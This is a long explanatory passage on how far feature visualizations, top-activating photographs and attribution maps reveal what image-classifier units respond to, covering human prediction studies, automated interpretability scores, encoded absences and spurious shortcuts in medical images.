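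Inner units have facets too. *Feature Visualization* describes a unit whose picture seemed to show the tops of dogs' heads, with eyes and downward curves. Further pictures had no eyes, and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit responds mostly to fur. The training images supported this and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

To get those further pictures, the researchers optimised several images at once and added a *diversity term* that rewards differences between them. For each image, they calculated a matrix G of how strongly pairs of channels respond in the same places:

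G_ij = Σ_positions h_i h_j

where h_i is the response of channel i at a position. The diversity term for a set of images is

C = −Σ_a Σ_(b≠a) cos(G_a, G_b)

with each matrix treated as one long list of numbers. It is highest when the images combine features in different ways. The weakness is that the search may create differences that have nothing to do with the target. Unrelated eyes sometimes appeared, and one set of pictures mixed several kinds of ball instead of separating them.

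Grouping real photographs first gives more natural facets. Görgün and colleagues divided the training images of each of three classes into ten clusters and made a VITAL picture from the 50 images nearest each cluster's centre. The pictures covered different parts of the class rather than all showing one type. For a misclassified photograph, you could use the closest cluster, so that a beaded bag isn't compared with a leather one. You would still want the relevance weighting, since every picture resembles its reference images.

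The target activation level also affects what a synthesised image shows. Zhou and colleagues generated pictures for one latent at increasing levels of activation. The low-activation pictures showed green courts with line markings, often without a ball. In the high-activation pictures, a tennis ball was always prominent and the surroundings varied more. Someone who saw only the strongest picture would call this a ball latent and might never suspect that a missing court could lower its activation. Moderate activations are therefore worth examining too, as they are with training photographs.

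### What pathologists could recognise

Synthesised images can be much harder to judge in specialist fields than when they show familiar objects such as purses. Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) tested them on microscope images of human tissue in *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*. Their classifier was UNI, a vision transformer made for pathology, with a new linear last layer. It was 92% accurate on nine types of colorectal tissue and 86% on eleven cancers.

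For each class, the researchers started from random images in frequency space and maximised the class's logit for 8,192 steps. Four pathologists then labelled both the synthesised images and real scans. On the nine tissues, Fleiss' κ, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, was 0.75 for scans and 0.31 for synthesised images.

Recognition varied widely between classes. Pathologists could usually recognise fat from its large empty bubbles and lymphocytes, a kind of immune cell, from their small, dense nuclei. Normal bowel lining and tumour tissue were also fairly recognisable. Pathologists often confused smooth muscle with the connective tissue around a tumour, both of which are pink and contain spindle-shaped cells. The eleven cancers were even harder to recognise, partly because gland-forming cancers from the colon, lung and prostate look alike.

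Gustav and colleagues attribute much of this ambiguity to real overlap between the diseases, because the pathologists also agreed less on scans of the cancers. Such overlap can't fully explain the result for the nine tissues, because the pathologists agreed closely on scans of those same tissues. Some of the loss must come from the pictures or from the features the network uses. The study didn't try MACO or VITAL, so better pictures may be possible.

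Experts can disagree about what a network's synthesised class images show, even when the network is highly accurate. Knowing that an image represents tumour tissue also makes it easier to see tumour tissue in it. It would be sensible to have several specialists describe the image without knowing its class before you look for one of its features in a misclassified scan.

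## How reliably these images reveal what a network uses

An image can be easy to describe and still mislead people about how a unit behaves. Raters in Zhou and colleagues' study scored how clearly four synthesised images shared a concept, but they were not asked which photographs would activate the latent. A stricter test is whether people who have seen the images can predict how the network will respond to a new picture.

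*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, defines two measures that go beyond impressions:

explanation utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

debugging utility = P(error fixed with the explanation) − P(error fixed without it)

To diagnose a misclassified photograph, you would want to know whether these images help people debug the classifier. The main experiments on top-activating and synthesised images measure how well people can predict activations from them, usually for single units rather than classes. If an image doesn't help people predict a unit's activation, it is unlikely to help them repair the classifier, but a good prediction score doesn't guarantee that it will.

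### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well people could predict what activates units of Inception-V1, an early convolutional network also called GoogLeNet. In the main version of the experiment, people saw nine reference images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it very weakly. These were either photographs or images synthesised with the method from *Feature Visualization*. People then chose which of two new photographs activated the unit more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

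| Experiment | Reference images | Correct with photographs | Correct with synthesised images |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 10 people | Nine strongest and nine weakest | 92% | 82% |
| Second, 23 people | Nine strongest and nine weakest | 91% | 72% |
| Second, 23 people | One strongest | 73% | 64% |

People performed close to chance without reference images, so both kinds of image helped. Photographs helped more, and people answered about 3.7 seconds faster with them. The size of the accuracy advantage is uncertain because accuracy with synthesised images differed by ten points between two small groups. Experts did no better than other participants, and choosing units with especially clear synthesised images made no significant difference.

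One objection is that the test favours photographs because the two new pictures were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose is to explain how a network handles natural images, which is a good reply for debugging, where the misclassified image is normally a photograph. A more serious limitation is that the two new pictures came from opposite ends of the unit's range. The researchers chose them this way to find out how helpful the explanatory images could be at best.

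People can also choose the right image in this task without understanding the unit. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongest reference images with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. They could work by elimination. If the weakest images all show snow and one of the new photographs does too, the other is probably the answer. Some of the accuracy in the table may therefore come from knowing what a unit doesn't respond to.

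### Predicting the effect of a change

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, set a harder task. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, covering a 90-by-90-pixel square in each. They placed one square where it reduced the activation most and the other where it reduced the activation least. People had to pick the copy that activated the unit more.

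This task is closer to debugging, because it requires knowing which part of a photograph matters. Suppose a unit responds to dogs' eyes. If you wrongly believe it responds to whole dog faces, you will still choose a dog over a landscape, since eyes and faces appear together. But you may choose wrongly when one square covers the eyes and the other covers the muzzle. Someone investigating why a network missed a purse likewise needs to know whether the buckle matters or the flap it fastens.

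There were five groups of 50 online participants, each with different reference images:

- synthesised images
- top-activating photographs
- a mixture of the two
- top-activating photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch
- no reference images

People were right 67% of the time with synthesised images and 60% with none, an explanation utility of seven percentage points. With the other three kinds of image, they were right 66% to 67% of the time. Synthesised images therefore gave no measurable advantage over the other kinds, although *Feature Visualization* had argued that optimisation separates the cause of a response from what merely accompanies it. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants, so lack of effort probably doesn't explain the result.

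Even the 60% is easy to explain, because covering the main object usually lowers the activation more than covering the background. Always choosing the copy with less of the main object covered gave the right answer about 63% of the time. That rule would mislead you about companion features such as bird feeders, which are outside the object. The average of 67% therefore may not apply to the features that matter most for many missing-evidence errors.

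People tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects on the activation, which is mildly encouraging because the shortfall calculation selects units with large effects. But people only had to predict the effect of hiding something. Diagnosing a missing feature requires predicting the effect of adding it, and adding it has to change the class margin as well as the unit's activation.

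### Ordinary photographs and larger models

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) again used the easier task with two photographs, this time on nine networks. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million adjustable numbers, and their training sets ranged from about one million to 400 million images. With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. Neither larger networks nor larger training sets made the units easier to understand.

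Synthesised images were less useful than photographs on every network where the researchers compared the two. They helped significantly more on a robust ResNet-50 than on an ordinary one, which supports the idea that robust models give more readable images. Photographs were still much more useful on the robust network.

The most worrying result for debugging came from testing less extreme photographs. For two of the networks, the researchers kept the same reference images but sampled the new photographs from around the 99th percentile, then the 95th and the 85th, instead of the very ends of the ranking. At the first step, accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photographs and fell almost to chance when they were synthesised images, although an image at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99% of the others do.

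The researchers found that the activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top, which suggests that the strongest images are not a separate group with its own meaning. People had just learned to recognise extreme cases. A purse that the network classifies correctly may have a buckle activation well below the extremes, and the misclassified one will be lower still, so both are in the range where people predict badly.

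### Scoring units without people

Experiments like these are too expensive to run on every unit you might want to inspect. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that measures how similar two images look. Let E⁺ be the strongest reference images for a unit and E⁻ the weakest. For a new photograph q, the program calculates

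Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

where s is the average similarity between q and the images in a set. If q⁺ is the new photograph with the higher activation and q⁻ the one with the lower, the probability of choosing correctly is

p = σ(α[Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)])

Here σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and α is a constant fitted to a small sample of human answers. The unit's score is the average of p over 20 pairs of photographs.

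The scores correlated with people's accuracy at 0.98 when averaged over each network and at 0.80 for individual units, which is about as high as the noise in the human data allows. The researchers then used the score to select the easiest and hardest units in two networks and tested 236 new people, who did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports correlations above 0.74 between people's judgements and the measures it computes, including how clear a unit is and how many different things it responds to.

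You could calculate such a score for the units with the largest shortfalls and be more cautious about those that score badly. But a high score doesn't always mean you know which feature a unit responds to, because photographs can be easy to match even when two features always appear together.

The researchers scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. More accurate ImageNet classifiers tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. Many of the human experiments used GoogLeNet, so their results may be too optimistic for a newer classifier. An exploratory comparison found no systematic advantage for sparse autoencoder latents over the original units, although people in an earlier manual survey had rated latents easier to interpret.

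Colin and colleagues used a task that people could not solve by elimination. They showed people a MACO image for a latent and nine top-activating photographs with their heatmaps, then asked them to click where the latent would be active in a new photograph. On their scale, a click on a spot of average importance scores 50. The median score was 86 for a vision transformer trained on labelled images, 79.7 for CLIP and 71 for DINOv2. In a separate task, people described what each latent represented. They were most confident about DINOv2's latents but agreed least in describing them, which suggests that confidence is a poor sign of understanding.

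Finding a feature in a new photograph is useful practice for debugging, because you have to check whether the misclassified image contains it. But the latents in this test were always important for the photograph people clicked on, so nobody had to notice that a feature was absent.

### What reconstructions add

In November 2026, Gu and colleagues tested low-activation images and reconstructions on pairs of similar photographs, which should make elimination harder. For SigLIP 2, a vision transformer, low-activation images raised the AI judge's accuracy by 1.7 to 6.9 percentage points, and reconstructions added another 0.4 to 1.6. Results for DINOv3, another vision transformer, were similar.

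To make a reconstruction, they take the vector h that the network holds for a patch of the photograph, and change it to

h′ = h + (γ − 1) z_k w_k

where z_k is the latent's activation on that patch, w_k is the latent's direction, and γ is the factor by which they want to multiply the activation. With γ = 1 nothing changes, with γ = 0 the latent's contribution disappears, and larger values exaggerate it. They change only the patches that account for most of the latent's activation.

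This method could distinguish two latents that had nearly the same top images and were active in nearly the same places. One affected whether a pattern was present, and the other affected how dense it was. Someone looking only at the top images could have given both the same name.

The reconstructions aren't always reliable. The latent changed in the intended direction in 64.4% of cases for latents of single patches and 87.0% for latents of the whole image. On ImageNet, adding reconstructions to DINOv3's top images, with no low-activation images included, lowered the judge's accuracy from 74.7% to 71.4%. Low-activation images are therefore the better first addition, and they are much easier to obtain.

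The choice of latents limits what the test can show about missing companions. Gu and colleagues left out latents with more than 20% of their activation on the background, so they would probably have excluded a latent for the grass around a cow. The formula also can't add missing evidence to the failed photograph. If the latent is inactive there, z_k is zero, and multiplying it by any γ leaves the photograph unchanged. You would have to make the reconstructions from other photographs in which the latent is active.

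### Comparing synthesised images with photographs inside the network

The human experiments don't explain why synthesised images are less useful. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, looked for a reason inside Inception-V1. If a synthesised image for "cat" captures how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units as photographs of cats, in both the middle and final layers.

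For each layer, they calculated the average rank correlation between the activations of two photographs of the same class (r_same), two photographs of different classes (r_diff), and a synthesised image and a photograph of its class (r_syn). They put the result on a common scale:

similarity = (r_syn − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

A similarity of 1 means that the synthesised image resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble one another, and 0 means that it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do. For example, if the correlation were 0.5 between photographs of the same class, 0.3 between photographs of different classes, and 0.32 between the synthesised image and photographs of its class, the similarity would be 0.1.

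Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, the similarity was close to 0, meaning that a synthesised cat and a photograph of a cat produced activations about as different as those produced by photographs of a cat and a pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third. Some difference is harmless in the earliest layers, since a picture can show a cat without a photograph's colours and textures, but it is more concerning in layers that respond to parts of objects.

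The penultimate layer is among the layers where the similarity rises, so a synthesised image may still give a fair idea of which late units support a class. It is a worse guide to what in a photograph activates those units, because the synthesised image seems to activate them along a different path through the network. Geirhos and colleagues tested only the method from *Feature Visualization*. VITAL would probably do better on the same check, but partly because it optimises something close to what the check measures.

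Someone who controls the model can also deliberately alter its synthesised images while keeping its answers on ordinary photographs almost the same, so an outside auditor shouldn't rely on the synthesised images alone.

### Why a maximum and a minimum aren't enough

Better optimisation might remove some of these faults, but Geirhos and colleagues also prove a limit that applies even to perfect optimisation. It concerns how well you can predict a unit's activation on some other image when you know exactly which images give its highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are.

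You could always guess the halfway value, (f_max + f_min)/2, and be wrong by at most half the range. By the theorem, no way of interpreting the two images can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general, or even guarantee that you can tell whether the activation is nearer to the maximum or the minimum. This is because many different functions have the same highest and lowest points but can take almost any values in between.

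A simple case shows why this matters for a missing feature. Take two invented units whose inputs run from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present):

| | Unit A: 0.9 × buckle + 0.1 × leather | Unit B: 0.1 × buckle + 0.9 × leather |
|---|---|---|
| Buckle and leather | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Leather without a buckle | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Units A and B both respond most strongly when the buckle and the leather are present, so a perfect synthesised image for either unit would show a leather bag with a buckle. Yet on a leather purse without a buckle, unit A is almost inactive, while unit B's activation hardly changes. You can't tell the two units apart from the images at the extremes of their activation.

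Extra knowledge about the function can help. If a unit depends on a single input and you know that the relationship is a straight line, the two extremes determine everything in between. You could also know a limit L on how fast the activation can change:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

L is the most that an activation can change per unit of distance between images. If the maximum activation is 1 and L is 0.5, any image within 0.4 of the best image has an activation of at least 0.8. This bound is useful for more distant images only if L is small, and adversarial examples show that L is large for ordinary networks. A robust model's activations change more slowly near its training photographs, but a synthesised image may be far from all of them.

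The theorem concerns the step from pixels to a unit's activation, where the function is complicated. In the last layer you can read the weights directly, so the shortfall calculation uses the known effect of a penultimate unit on the margin, though what that unit responds to is still uncertain.

It is also a statement about guarantees. Synthesised images can still be useful in practice, and people in the experiments did better with them than without. It suggests that finding images from the middle of a unit's range is worth more effort than finding a slightly better maximum. In the invented case, one photograph of a leather bag without a buckle, together with its activation, would be enough to distinguish the two units.

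### Limits of training exemplars

Photographs did at least as well as synthesised images in all these experiments, but they are poor at separating features that nearly always occur together. If buckles and flaps always appear together in the training set, no training photograph can show which of the two a unit responds to. Low-activation images won't help either, because they will lack both. You need a picture that has one without the other, and you may have to make it yourself.

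A feature can also appear in every top image while contributing little. Suppose a buckle adds 4 to a unit's activation and a golden colour adds 0.5. If the training set contains 500 purses with equally prominent buckles, 50 of them golden, the top nine images will all show golden buckles. You might conclude that the unit requires gold, but a purse with a silver buckle would still have an activation of 4 out of a possible 4.5. The top images tend to combine every feature that raises the activation, so a feature they all share may not be required.

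The network may not need a feature that one unit requires to recognise a purse, since it can also recognise one through other units.

If a unit responds to both violins and dogs, but the 50 images that activate it most all show violins and dogs first appear at rank 200, someone investigating why the network missed a dog could wrongly dismiss the unit as irrelevant.

The top images also depend on which collection you search. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this for a language model in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, where they collected the ten sentences that most activated each neuron. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a set of online questions were about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described events and began with a date, and those from novels were about people taking out documents, business cards or a walkie-talkie. Each set suggested a clear meaning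 for the neuron, but the three meanings were unrelated.

The researchers labelled the top sentences for 25 neurons and found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four collections. They also tested 33 directions, each a random mixture of neurons. Both annotators found a pattern in 82% of the top sets for these random directions, compared with 80% for neurons and 14% for sets of sentences chosen at random. A consistent set of top examples is therefore weak evidence that the network uses a direction for anything in particular.

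Part of the explanation is that the model places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours and have something in common. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region, so a different group of neighbours lies furthest along a given direction in each collection.

Image classifiers also place similar pictures close together, so the same thing could happen with photographs, though this study doesn't show how often. For a classifier trained on ImageNet, the training set is still the natural place to start, because the network learned its features there. The risk is greater for models such as CLIP, since researchers often search ImageNet rather than the much larger collection CLIP learned from. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several collections. For example, the claim that a unit detects buckles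 is more credible if the unit also picks out buckles in a set of street photographs.

### Features that nobody suspects

In most of these experiments, people knew there was something to find, but someone debugging a classifier may not know that it relies on, say, a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations would reveal such a feature.

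They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after adding a spurious feature to the images of one class: a small tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as spurious if adding the feature to other images switched its answer to that class more than 85% of the time. They then compared explanations from these networks with those from sound ones.

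The explanations were heatmaps, rankings of training images by influence functions, and TCAV, which measures how much a class score depends on a concept the user chose in advance. Top-activating images and activation maximisation were not included, so the results apply to them only indirectly. The influence rankings are the closest, since they also explain an answer by showing training images.

When the test image contained the planted feature, the top-ranked training images from a spurious network contained it more often than those from a sound network. This helps only if you already know which feature to look for and which test images to use. When the test image lacked the feature, the spurious and sound networks did not differ significantly in how many of the top-ranked images belonged to the correct class. You face much the same problem when a network misses an object that appears without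 its usual companion.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate dog-breed classifiers. The scale ran from 1 (definitely wouldn't recommend using it) to 5 (definitely would). Some had been warned about possible spurious features. The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
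|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the spurious model. People shown heatmaps or TCAV results gave it a median rating of 3, compared with 4 for the sound model, so they may have noticed something odd. People shown influential training images gave a median rating of 3 in every case, which suggests that the images made them more doubtful without helping them tell the models apart. Only people who had been warned and saw TCAV results rated the spurious model on the negative side of the scale.

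*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion, that some types of explanation may be effective. It proposes a way to compare them when the spurious feature is unknown. A computed score can show that an explanation contains useful information, but not whether a person would notice it.

### Using the images to form hypotheses

People who defend synthesised images can accept most of this evidence. *Feature Visualization* itself warned in 2017 that such images would never give a fully satisfactory understanding on their own. Borowski and colleagues describe a view of interpretability as a natural science, in which researchers study a network closely and make claims about it that later evidence can overturn. On this view, researchers use an image to suggest what a unit might respond to, then test that idea with an experiment. Geirhos and colleagues, who are critical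 of these images, similarly recommend them for exploring a network but not for confirming a conclusion about it, and advise combining them with photographs from the dataset.

This is a reasonable defence. If the images only need to suggest hypotheses, they can be wrong quite often, provided that testing is easy and the right feature is usually among the suggestions. None of these experiments measured how often the right feature is suggested. Adebayo and colleagues' results are a reason for concern, because people can't test a feature that never occurs to them. But the component images that revealed the bird feeders show that the right display can reveal a feature that another has missed.

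The experiments support looking for hypotheses in photographs before turning to synthesised images. It also helps to list every explanation that fits each unit, such as "buckle", "any shiny metal" and "a flap with something fastened to it", not just the most obvious one. These explanations predict different results when you add a buckle, a plain flap or a metal ring to the misclassified purse.

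## When the network counts the absence of a feature as evidence

A failed purse can have a low buckle activation even if it has a perfectly good buckle, because something else in the photograph may suppress the activation. Explanations such as "buckle" and "any shiny metal" apply only if the purse lacks something, but the shortfall calculation gives much the same numbers whether the feature is missing or suppressed. If it is suppressed, you have to find something to remove from the picture rather than something to add, and neither the top-activating images nor the usual synthesised ones will show what to remove.

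Hesse and colleagues call this an *encoded absence*. A unit j encodes the absence of a feature if adding the feature to an image, with everything else unchanged, lowers the unit's activation:

z_j(image with the feature) < z_j(image without the feature)

A unit that simply ignores the feature doesn't qualify, because its activation would stay the same.

### How a network encodes an absence

A unit that responds to the absence of a feature needs a negative weight from an earlier unit that detects the feature, and a positive input from somewhere else. Without the positive input, a unit followed by a ReLU would output zero whether or not the feature was present. The positive input can come from another feature, an average over the previous layer, or the unit's own bias.

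Suppose the buckle unit in the invented purse network calculates

buckle unit = ReLU(1.3 × buckle detector − 1 × strap detector)

where the two detectors are units in an earlier layer.

| Photograph | Buckle detector | Strap detector | Value before the ReLU | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buckle, no padded strap | 1 | 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Buckle and padded strap | 1 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
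| Padded strap, no buckle | 0 | 1.2 | −1.2 | 0 |

The purse with both a buckle and a strap has a buckle activation of 0.1, the same as the failed purse in the earlier example. The shortfall calculation would again attribute 2.8 of the lost margin to the buckle unit, although the buckle is in plain view. Without the strap, the activation would rise by 1.2, which would add 2.4 to the margin.

A negative weight in the last layer suppresses a logit in the same way, but this is easier to spot because the suppressing unit has its own line in the shortfall calculation. Suppression in earlier layers shows up only as another unit's low activation.

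### A network that detects a missing green pixel

Hesse and colleagues trained a network small enough that a person can read its mechanism from its weights. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels and contains 8 to 12 pixels that are red, blue or a mixture of the two. Half of the images also contain one green pixel and form class 1. The rest form class 2, which has no feature of its own.

The first layer has two channels. After training, one responds to red and blue pixels and the other to green. Each class score is a weighted sum of these two channels, averaged over the image. For class 2, the red-and-blue channel has a positive weight and the green channel a negative one.

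Suppose that each red or blue pixel adds 1 to the class 2 score and a green pixel subtracts 20, ignoring the division by the number of pixels. An image with 8 to 12 red and blue pixels then scores between 8 and 12 without a green pixel, and between −12 and −8 with one. The red and blue pixels carry no information about the class and only provide the positive input that the green pixel outweighs.

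The class 1 score has the opposite signs, so it encodes the absence of red and blue pixels, though this encoding is useless for the task. A network can evidently learn to encode an absence as a by-product. Training didn't always succeed, and the results come from the best of five runs, so the experiment shows that a network can learn this mechanism but not how often networks do.

### Why the usual searches hide the suppressing feature

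The patches that raise the class 2 score most are red and blue pixels, and a heatmap of a class 2 image marks the same pixels. Green appears in neither, because the images that score highest have none. Activation maximisation doesn't show green either, because any green lowers the score and the search removes it.

Low-activation photographs helped the AI judge in Gu and colleagues' experiments, but they only partly solve the problem because the ReLU turns every negative value into zero. A photograph that has nothing to do with the unit can therefore get the same activation as one that strongly suppresses it. For one unit described in *Curve Detectors*, the average value before the ReLU is about −200, and the unit is active in only 11% of cases, with an activation of zero in the other 89%. Values near zero before the ReLU often came from straight lines, so the images that push the unit far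 below zero are a different group, but activations after the ReLU can't separate the two groups.

Comparing two images doesn't fully solve the problem either. Hesse and colleagues tried a method that swaps patches between two images, one from each class, to find which swap changes the network's answer. It correctly picked out the green pixel, but the result would have been the same whether the network used green as evidence for class 1, its absence as evidence for class 2, or both.

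### Searching for the minimum

One remedy is to turn the search around and look for the input that makes the unit's value as low as possible:

x* = argmin z_j(x)

Here z_j is the value before the activation function. The program is the same as for activation maximisation, with the sign reversed. *Feature Visualization* mentioned such "very negative" examples in 2017, but Hesse and colleagues argue that earlier work treated them as a technical variant and didn't connect them with absent features. You can also search the dataset for the photographs or patches with the lowest values of z_j.

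The other remedy is to compute an attribution map for a class on images of other classes. Photographs of purses seldom contain whatever suppresses the "purse" score, so their maps can't mark it. A "purse" map computed on photographs of backpacks might mark the padded straps as negative. In the green-pixel network, the class 2 map of a class 1 image marked the green pixel as negative.

These searches supplement the usual ones. Hesse and colleagues also built a small network by hand, copying a model of how flies detect motion. One of its outputs adds rightward movement and subtracts leftward movement. The highest-scoring patch showed only rightward movement and the lowest-scoring patch only leftward movement, so you would need both patches to describe the output correctly.

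If something in a misclassified photograph suppresses the correct class, an ordinary map for that class can mark it, because it is in the picture, provided the map keeps negative values. *End-to-end Feature Alignment* (2026) compares several kinds of map, including maps for a photograph of a shipping crate in which a nearby rubbish bin pushed the network towards a wrong answer. Methods that cover parts of the image and measure the effect marked both positive and negative evidence, while the paper's own maps showed only positive values. Removing pixels according to the covering methods could raise accuracy, possibly because of those negative values.

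### Inserting patches into photographs

Hesse and colleagues tested whether ordinary ImageNet classifiers encode absences. They slid a 48-by-48-pixel window across the validation photographs and kept the eight patches that gave each late unit its lowest values. They then pasted one of that unit's eight patches into a random corner of each of the 100 photographs that activated it most. As a control, they pasted in random patches, which create the same unnatural edges. The table shows the average activation over all units.

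| Network | No patch | Least-activating patch | Random patch | Most-activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 0.94 | 2.68 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.24 | −0.18 | −0.17 |

In the two convolutional networks, the least-activating patches removed most of the activation, while random patches removed about a tenth. The result for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, is harder to interpret. The vector it uses for its final answer hardly reacted to small patches, so the researchers instead measured the lowest value at any position in the image. This measurement shows local suppression, but it doesn't show that the suppression affects the final answer.

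They also tested an older method that describes units with logical expressions containing "not". Patches showing the negated feature lowered the activation no more than random patches did. In those expressions, "not snow" only means that the unit tends to be inactive where there is snow, which isn't evidence that snow suppresses the unit.

The least-activating patches had a statistically significant effect on all 512 units in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 in ViT-B/16. Some patch was likely to lower almost any unit's activation, because the patches are the most extreme ones in a large dataset and most units probably have some negative incoming weights. These counts don't measure how often suppression changes the network's answer.

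In a further experiment on ResNet-50, Hesse and colleagues took every validation photograph that the network classified correctly, found the most important penultimate unit, and pasted that unit's eight least-activating patches around the border. The network's answer changed in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches. But a patch from a photograph of another breed of dog, for example, also adds evidence for that breed. When they prevented this by capping every unit's activation at its original value, the figures fell to 8.2% and 3.5%.

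So suppression alone changed fewer than one answer in ten, and most of the 84% apparently came from added evidence for other classes. The researchers consider 8.2% a conservative estimate, because they chose the patches using a single unit. Photographs that the network only just gets right may also be more vulnerable than average.

Suppression seems to help a network most in separating similar classes. In several ResNet-50 units that matter for one class, the least-activating patches came from a closely related class. One unit that supports "Border collie" had its lowest values on patches of Leonbergers, another dog breed. This would help the network recognise a collie whose snout is hidden, since the absence of Leonberger features still counts as evidence for "Border collie", but it could also make the network miss a collie standing next to a Leonberger. The examples make the units look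 more consistent than they are, because the researchers chose three of the eight patches by hand, and the full sets for two units showed several unrelated things.

### Coloured patches in pictures of skin lesions

Suppression can be dangerous in medicine. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) studied a public collection of skin photographs. Coloured stickers, used for calibrating colours, appeared in 46% of the photographs of benign lesions and in none of those of malignant ones. They trained a standard network on these photographs and then inserted stickers into 361 pictures of malignant lesions. The share it recognised as malignant fell from 88.6% to 19.1%.

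The lesions were still fully visible, so searching them for a missing sign of cancer would not reveal the cause. Filling the same area with artificial skin didn't produce similar drops, which rules out the sticker's position as the explanation. Unfamiliarity may explain some of the effect, however, because a second network, trained on images with all the stickers painted over, also fell from 83.9% to 51.2% when stickers appeared.

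The original network also made ordinary errors from missing evidence. When Nauta and colleagues painted over the stickers in benign pictures, the network classified about a fifth of those pictures as malignant.

With only two classes, evidence for "benign" and evidence against "malignant" have the same effect on the answer. The difference matters when you try to correct the network, as Hesse and colleagues showed with a more extreme version of the problem. They put an artificial coloured patch on every benign training image and on none of the malignant ones. One way to discourage a network from using the patch is to add a penalty to its training loss:

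loss = classification loss + 2λ |A(x, t) P(x)| / |P(x)|

A(x, t) is the attribution map for the correct class t, P(x) is 1 inside the coloured patch and 0 elsewhere, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Only benign images had patches, so this penalises using the patch as evidence for "benign". It does nothing about the patch lowering the "malignant" score. To cover that as well, the researchers added the map for the other class, t′:

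loss = classification loss + λ (|A(x, t) P(x)| + |A(x, t′) P(x)|) / |P(x)|

They tested the networks on equal numbers of benign and malignant images, with these average accuracies over five runs:

| Correction | Patches on benign images | No patches | Patches on malignant images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Presence only | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Presence and absence | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 |

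The last column gives results for images that reverse the association the networks had learned. After the presence-only correction, the network recognised 88% of malignant images without a patch but only 17% of those with one. Correcting for absence as well raised the share recognised with a patch to 43%.

Hesse and colleagues conclude that their method removes the bias, because a network trained without any patches also had an accuracy of 0.81 on images without patches. The last column suggests that this conclusion is too strong. Guessing would score 0.5 on the balanced set, and the corrected network still missed over half of the malignant lesions next to a patch. Some of those misses could be due to unfamiliarity, as with Nauta and colleagues' second network, but there is no figure for the network trained without patches on such lesions.

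The absence correction helped less in a vision transformer, where it raised accuracy on the reversed images from 0.56 to 0.60. When only half of the training images had the bias, the correction raised accuracy in the original type of network from 0.46 to 0.64.

### Limits of the two remedies

Computing maps on other classes' images takes a lot of processing. It roughly doubled the processing needed to train the skin-lesion network, which has only two classes, whereas ImageNet has 1,000. Hesse and colleagues suggest finding the least-activating patches first and computing maps only for the photographs they came from. In a ResNet-50, these photographs had an average negative attribution of 178, compared with 112 for random photographs, so the shortcut helps, but negative attribution is high even in random photographs.

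Attribution maps are also noisy, and a negative area doesn't guarantee that the network encodes an absence. Removing an object from a photograph means putting something else in its place, which may have its own effect. The experiments assume that single units correspond to features, although the same definition works for a combination of units. In networks whose activation function passes negative values to the next layer, a unit could represent a feature's presence with a negative value, so a low value wouldn't necessarily mean suppression.

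### Telling the two cases apart in one photograph

The first value to check is the pre-ReLU activation of the unit with the largest shortfall. If the photograph only lacks a buckle, this value should be close to those for other photographs without buckles. A much lower value suggests suppression, as does a low value for a purse with a visible buckle.

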